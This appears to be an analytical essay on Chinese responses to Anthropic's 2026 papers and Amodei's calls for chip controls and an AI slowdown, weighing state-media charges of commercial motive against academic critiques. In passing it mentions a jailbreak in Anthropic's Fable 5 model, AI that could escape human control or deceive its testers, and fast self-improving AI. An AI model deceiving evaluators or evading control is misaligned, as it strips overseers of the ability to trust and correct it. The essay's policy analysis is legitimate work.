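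ABC Color points out that Beijing answers criticism of its military spending in the same way, by insisting that China's development threatens nobody and that Washington wants to hold it back. Much of the editorial could therefore have appeared regardless of what Amodei wrote. To Chinese readers, his request for still tighter controls also looks like a continuation of earlier US pressure, even though it comes with a call for caution about AI. The introduction to Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, traces how that pressure mounted over nearly a decade, from the first Trump administration's blacklisting of Huawei to reports that the second had considered a ban on Chinese models.

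The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese experts for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, which People's Daily Online reprinted. Xiang Ligang, the commentator who found Amodei's argument contradictory, was the harshest. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics at a research institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have a short-term incentive to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, he said, they treat its makers as "strategic infrastructure" rather than ordinary companies, which raises the makers' valuations and keeps competitors out.

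Liu's explanation is plausible but not specific to Anthropic, since Chinese developers have the same incentive in a country whose government treats AI as a national priority. Liu also warned that the long-term risks deserve serious attention, and said the two countries can compete in AI without making safety rules wholly zero-sum. In his view, mature governance means ensuring that people keep ultimate control over AI "regardless of who develops it".

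The Global Times relied heavily on Western sources for its charge of commercial motives. It cited scepticism reported by the BBC and The Atlantic, and the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks had made a similar accusation in July. Readers who distrust Chinese state media therefore can't dismiss the suspicion as propaganda, but its appearance in the Global Times isn't further evidence for it.

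China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, also criticised Altman and Musk because both had endorsed Amodei's call. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* says the newspaper called their "alliance" a coordinated response to Chinese competition and pressure from American regulators. China Daily argued that the three men wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited. It added that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

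China Daily also claimed that American efforts to hold China back had failed, citing DeepSeek and Kimi K3 as proof. The Global Times, meanwhile, accused Amodei of trying to strangle Chinese AI with much the same measures. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a government can resent a hostile policy that doesn't work, but Beijing's anger is easier to understand if the chip controls hurt, as Anthropic believes.

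### The reaction to the May paper

Two weeks after Anthropic published its *2028* paper, Science and Technology Daily ran a reply by Liang and Hu (2026), *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*. They called Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed", presumably because it appeared while Trump was in Beijing to meet Xi. They also said a technology company advising its government on containing China was "outside its lane", and noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000.

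Liang and Hu attribute three commercial aims to Anthropic: to make itself look better by portraying Chinese AI as dependent on American chips and copied models, to weaken its competitors by asking Washington to restrict them, and to win customers abroad through government promotion of American AI. They trace all three aims to Anthropic's high prices. They cite a comparison in which generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models costs two to three times as much as with OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's, and they advise Anthropic to charge less.

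The price gap does give Anthropic reason to worry about Chinese competitors, but Amodei made his case for chip controls before that threat emerged. Liang and Hu also say that Anthropic recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue, but they leave out the paper's passage in favour of safety talks with Chinese experts. They don't discuss whether the paper's claims about chips are true.

Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, disputed the premises of Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He noted that Anthropic had moved its predicted date for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028. Ding has studied how more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies spread. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He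 therefore doubts that a slightly better model would quickly give either country a military advantage. He also doubts that China would put AI to use faster, since its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the case for chip controls changes, because their benefit comes early, while Chinese labs are short of chips, and their main drawback comes later, if China builds a chip industry that American rules can't restrict. Ding concedes that AI might spread faster than electricity did if it speeds up its own development, and one of his readers complained that he gives this possibility only a sentence. The complaint is stronger now than it was in May, because AI does a growing share of the labs' research. But that is different from an army or an economy reorganising itself around the technology, which Ding expects to be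 slow.

Ding's critique is harder for Anthropic to answer than Liang and Hu's because he gives reasons to think that some of the company's conclusions are false, while they explain why it might want them to be true.

### The Fudan analysis

The most careful Chinese study of Anthropic's motives is Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui. It examines *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June essay setting out his coalition of democracies. The study dates the essay to the day before the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Yao and Guo could therefore compare what Anthropic says about safety when it proposes rules for the whole industry with what it says when the government restricts Anthropic's own models.

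Yao Xu and Guo begin with Anthropic's investors. Amodei's essay describes catastrophic risks and then presents Anthropic as a company that knows how to manage them. He mentions its support for safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, its promise to cover increases in electricity prices, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he offers as an example of how to separate power within an AI company. Yao Xu and Guo argue that this turns a reputation for safety into an asset that investors can price before a stock market listing. They write that safety claims and commercial interests can "reinforce each other", but unlike the state newspapers, they don't treat this as proof of bad faith.

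They next argue that compulsory testing would burden smaller developers more than Anthropic. Anthropic already pays for adversarial tests and compliance reviews under its own safety policy, so a law requiring them would cost it little extra. Smaller startups, universities and open-source developers would have to start from nothing. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for a startup with $10 million.

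This is a real effect of regulation, but Amodei's proposal would soften it by covering only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Few universities or small startups use that much. The effect on Chinese competitors would depend on the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover OpenAI's GPT-5 and exempt Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company that wanted testing rules mainly to hold back cheap Chinese models would have chosen a different measure.

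Yao Xu and Guo's best evidence is Anthropic's reply to the Commerce Department. In his essay, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. When the government acted against Fable 5, Anthropic called the problem a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the same capability was widely available in other models, including GPT-5.5. The Fudan researchers conclude that a company has a strong reason to say the danger is limited once a restriction threatens its sales and reputation.

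Anthropic could reply that it had asked for testing by qualified outsiders, and that supporting such a system doesn't oblige it to accept every government order. That is reasonable, and the company may have been right about the jailbreak. But outsiders had to take its word for how serious the flaw was. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside the labs so that nobody has to rely on a company's word, and this episode is a good reason to have them.

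Yao Xu and Guo think Amodei was trying to repair Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration. They point out that he wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only in "domestic use", and argue that the ban would apply everywhere if he were concerned with everyone's safety. They also see his coalition and his support for export controls as an effort to show that Anthropic shares the administration's aims.

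Yao Xu and Guo's observation about weapons is fair, but their explanation is weaker. Amodei first proposed the coalition before Trump returned to office, and he has repeatedly attacked the administration's decision to sell China H200 chips. In another Fudan University article, Jiang Tianjiao describes how the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 because the company would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Yao Xu and Guo could reply that this was the quarrel Amodei needed to repair. But he could have ended it by accepting the Pentagon's terms, and the limit on autonomous weapons that he defended also applied outside the United States.

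Yao Xu and Guo are more persuasive about how the strategy affected Anthropic. Amodei had asked for American technology to be kept from adversaries, and the government then issued an order so broad that the company had to withdraw both models from everyone. They take this as a warning to any company that ties itself closely to state power.

### Scholars who share part of the concern

The Global Times reports that the third expert in its article, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, said Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage. She had made a subtler case in the South China Morning Post that April. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026) argues that Washington used to worry mainly about ethical risks and harm from algorithms, but has since merged safety with national security. She gives the example of distillation,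 which she describes as a common technique of uncertain legal status that American companies have used on each other and now present as a threat to the nation.

She worries more about who gets shut out than about Anthropic's profits. Developing countries often depend on a handful of foreign firms for advanced AI, and many lack the money and time to build their own. If safety rules serve mainly to raise barriers, she writes, these countries will fall further behind. She wants to stop "security narratives from becoming tools of exclusion" and considers talks on military AI and infrastructure security more urgent than before. The contrast with her remarks in September suggests that a few lines in a state newspaper don't reliably show what a Chinese scholar thinks.

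Xiao also wrote the opening chapter of a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The chapter's title calls AI safety a topic for cooperation that the two countries should not neglect. The centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, so its interest in the subject predates the dispute with Anthropic.

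Other researchers at Fudan have taken up Amodei's worry about AI that builds better AI. In an analysis of Anthropic's report on the subject, they describe the danger that models could improve faster than governments can respond, until it is too late to intervene. They repeat Anthropic's figure that Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code, with the caution that lines of code are not the same as productivity. They do not endorse a slowdown, but they treat the company's technical claims as worth examining.

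Some of the strongest Chinese complaints are practical. Researchers quoted in an article on Fudan University's website warn that restricted models and tighter rules on data are splitting the AI community and eroding the shared benchmarks and evidence needed to govern the technology. One professor says he moved back to China partly because Western countries were refusing visas to more of his Chinese doctoral students. Anthropic also has reason to worry about these barriers, because it hopes its safety methods will spread to China.

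### Yao Shunyu's departure

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist and AI researcher, left Anthropic in 2025 partly because of its statements about China. He had joined on 1 October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) gives two main reasons for leaving and attributes about 40% of the decision to strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation".

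He distinguished between the company's statements and his colleagues, and he still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI research. He estimated that other reasons accounted for more than half of his decision. The Chinese-language site 51.ca reprinted his reasons in full, but its headline mentioned only his opposition to the anti-China statements.

One resignation can't show how Chinese researchers in general feel about Anthropic, but it does show that the company's language can help drive away staff, in addition to the revenue lost from Chinese customers. In his public reasons, Yao objected more to the words than to any particular policy, and Anthropic could have announced the same restrictions without that language.

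In September 2025, Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude. China's Foreign Ministry gave a stock response, that China opposes turning technology and trade into political tools and weapons. The Chinese edition of the Global Times used the words "commercial hype" in its headline, but the same article reported that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue, which is a reason to doubt that the company did it for publicity.

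### Do Chinese writers treat the companies differently?

Chinese critics single out Anthropic when writing about chip controls and its policy papers, but tend to group the American companies together when writing about distillation or the slowdown.

| Source | Companies discussed | Main criticism | What it accepts about AI's risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao, April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet | Security arguments shut others out | Talks on military AI and infrastructure are urgent |
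| Liang and Hu, May 2026 | Anthropic, with OpenAI as a cheaper rival | Anthropic fears low-cost competition | Not discussed |
| Fudan University, June 2026 | Anthropic | Safety claims serve its commercial and political aims | Compulsory testing would help with technical risks |
| Yuyuan Tantian, August 2026 | Anthropic | American companies help to write rules for everyone | Real security threats exist |
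| Global Times editorial, September 2026 | Anthropic | Containment presented as safety | People could lose control of AI |
| China Daily, September 2026 | Amodei, Altman and Musk together | A joint response to Chinese competition | Neither country can manage some risks alone |

China Daily's term "alliance" obscures some large differences. Altman has doubted that chip controls work, and Musk once expected Beijing to help regulate AI. If Chinese officials wanted to encourage the American executives most open to working with them, treating all three as one hostile group was a poor way to do it.

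Liu's and Xiao's explanations also apply to companies they weren't asked about. OpenAI, for instance, was preparing to sell shares too. Anthropic probably attracts more criticism because it has argued for chip controls longest and most openly, and has gone furthest in excluding Chinese customers.

Some Chinese writers become more sympathetic to Anthropic when it is in conflict with its own government. When the June order forced the company to withdraw its two models, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) blamed Washington for tactics that recalled the Cold War. The article appeared in China Daily, which three months later accused Amodei of trying to blunt China's advance. Jiang's account of the dispute with the Pentagon treats Anthropic's refusal as an ethical stand. In both cases the writers mainly criticize the American government and use Anthropic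 as evidence against it.

### Does Beijing take AI risk seriously?

Kendra Schaefer thinks China's response to the September essay only looked dismissive. In her view, Beijing takes AI risk seriously and plans a good deal of regulation, but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem.

Much of the evidence supports her. The day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security called for faster work on AI safeguards. In its attack, China Daily also asked for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone. Tom's Hardware notes that China's standards agency and internet regulator have also said AI needs monitoring because it may escape human control. Chinese experts have set up their own AI safety organisation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this as a sign that concern about the technology can spread between very different political systems, though it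 takes different forms in each.

Those forms matter because "risk" doesn't always mean the same thing in Beijing as it does at Anthropic. Chen named threats to China's political and ideological security among his main concerns. A system built to manage those threats might censor what models say and do nothing about a model that deceives the engineers testing it. Schaefer says Chen also addressed some of the existential risks, so his concerns partly overlap with Anthropic's. But an American lab can't tell from a statement that China takes AI risk seriously how many of the lab's own concerns Beijing has in mind.

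The second half of her reading is well supported. None of the officials or state newspapers that answered Amodei accepted that Chinese progress makes the world less safe. The Chinese government can agree with him that powerful AI is dangerous whoever builds it, but agreeing that the danger is worse under an authoritarian government would mean condemning its own political system.

Schaefer also explains why Beijing would be reluctant to restrict open-weight models. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are now built on Chinese models, and open weights have become part of China's global position. She thinks a major security incident could change the government's mind. But based on its handling of Covid-19, she expects it would close itself off instead of telling other countries what had happened. If she is right, the channel for reporting AI incidents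 that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would be least reliable in the kind of emergency it is meant for. She is reasoning from a single precedent, and a disease is different from a software failure, but her concern is a good reason to settle the reporting rules in advance.

Beijing's concern about AI could still lead to safer systems in China without an agreement. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel", meaning that each country develops the technology and reduces its risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. On this view, the most important decisions will be domestic, and contact between the two countries can help improve them. The approach fits Schaefer's reading well, because China could regulate its labs without admitting that their progress threatens anyone. It would do less for Amodei's slowdown, since neither country would know whether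 the other was holding back.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, sees a difficulty for Beijing in such a slowdown. If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" She thinks each government mainly wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokehold. That would explain why Chinese officials who worry about AI still react so strongly to the chip controls.

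### What Anthropic would answer

Amodei has already denied the commercial charge, according to Quartz (2026), after Sacks suggested in July that Anthropic was using safety to shield its closed models from competition. A denial proves little by itself, but his long record of arguing for chip controls and the customers Anthropic turned away are better evidence for it than anything Chinese critics have produced against it.

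Anthropic would respond to the complaint that it treats Chinese progress as a threat by saying that it objects to the Communist Party. The company introduced its May paper by warning about "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party", which it fears will use AI to repress their citizens and shift the balance of power. The evidence from Xinjiang makes that fear reasonable. But the measures it recommends affect every Chinese company, including those that only want to sell a cheaper chatbot. Anthropic justifies this by saying that Chinese law lets the state demand any company's help. Ding partly supports this argument. He says Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a lab to share a discovery with the government, but he finds the rules ambiguous about whom they cover.

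Yuyuan Tantian's objection that American companies want to write the rules and call them safety is harder to answer. Amodei largely agrees with its demand that American labs also face audits and disclosure, since he wants compulsory testing and outside evaluators. If Washington adopted his proposals, it would meet most of the account's first condition.

He has no equally good answer to the second point, that both sides should decide together where security ends and competition begins. Anthropic's measures serve both security and competition, and the company does not claim to be neutral between the two countries. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". Many Americans would expect that, but it gives Chinese officials little reason to let Anthropic help define which Chinese models are dangerous.

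Anthropic's remaining argument is that democracies restrain themselves, and it can point to its own refusal to drop its limits on how the Pentagon used Claude. That refusal lost Anthropic government business and is real evidence of independence. But Chen Yixin fears that foreign agencies will use models like Mythos to break into China's networks, and a ban on surveillance inside the United States does not address that, so the refusal would reassure him less than it would an American worried about domestic surveillance.
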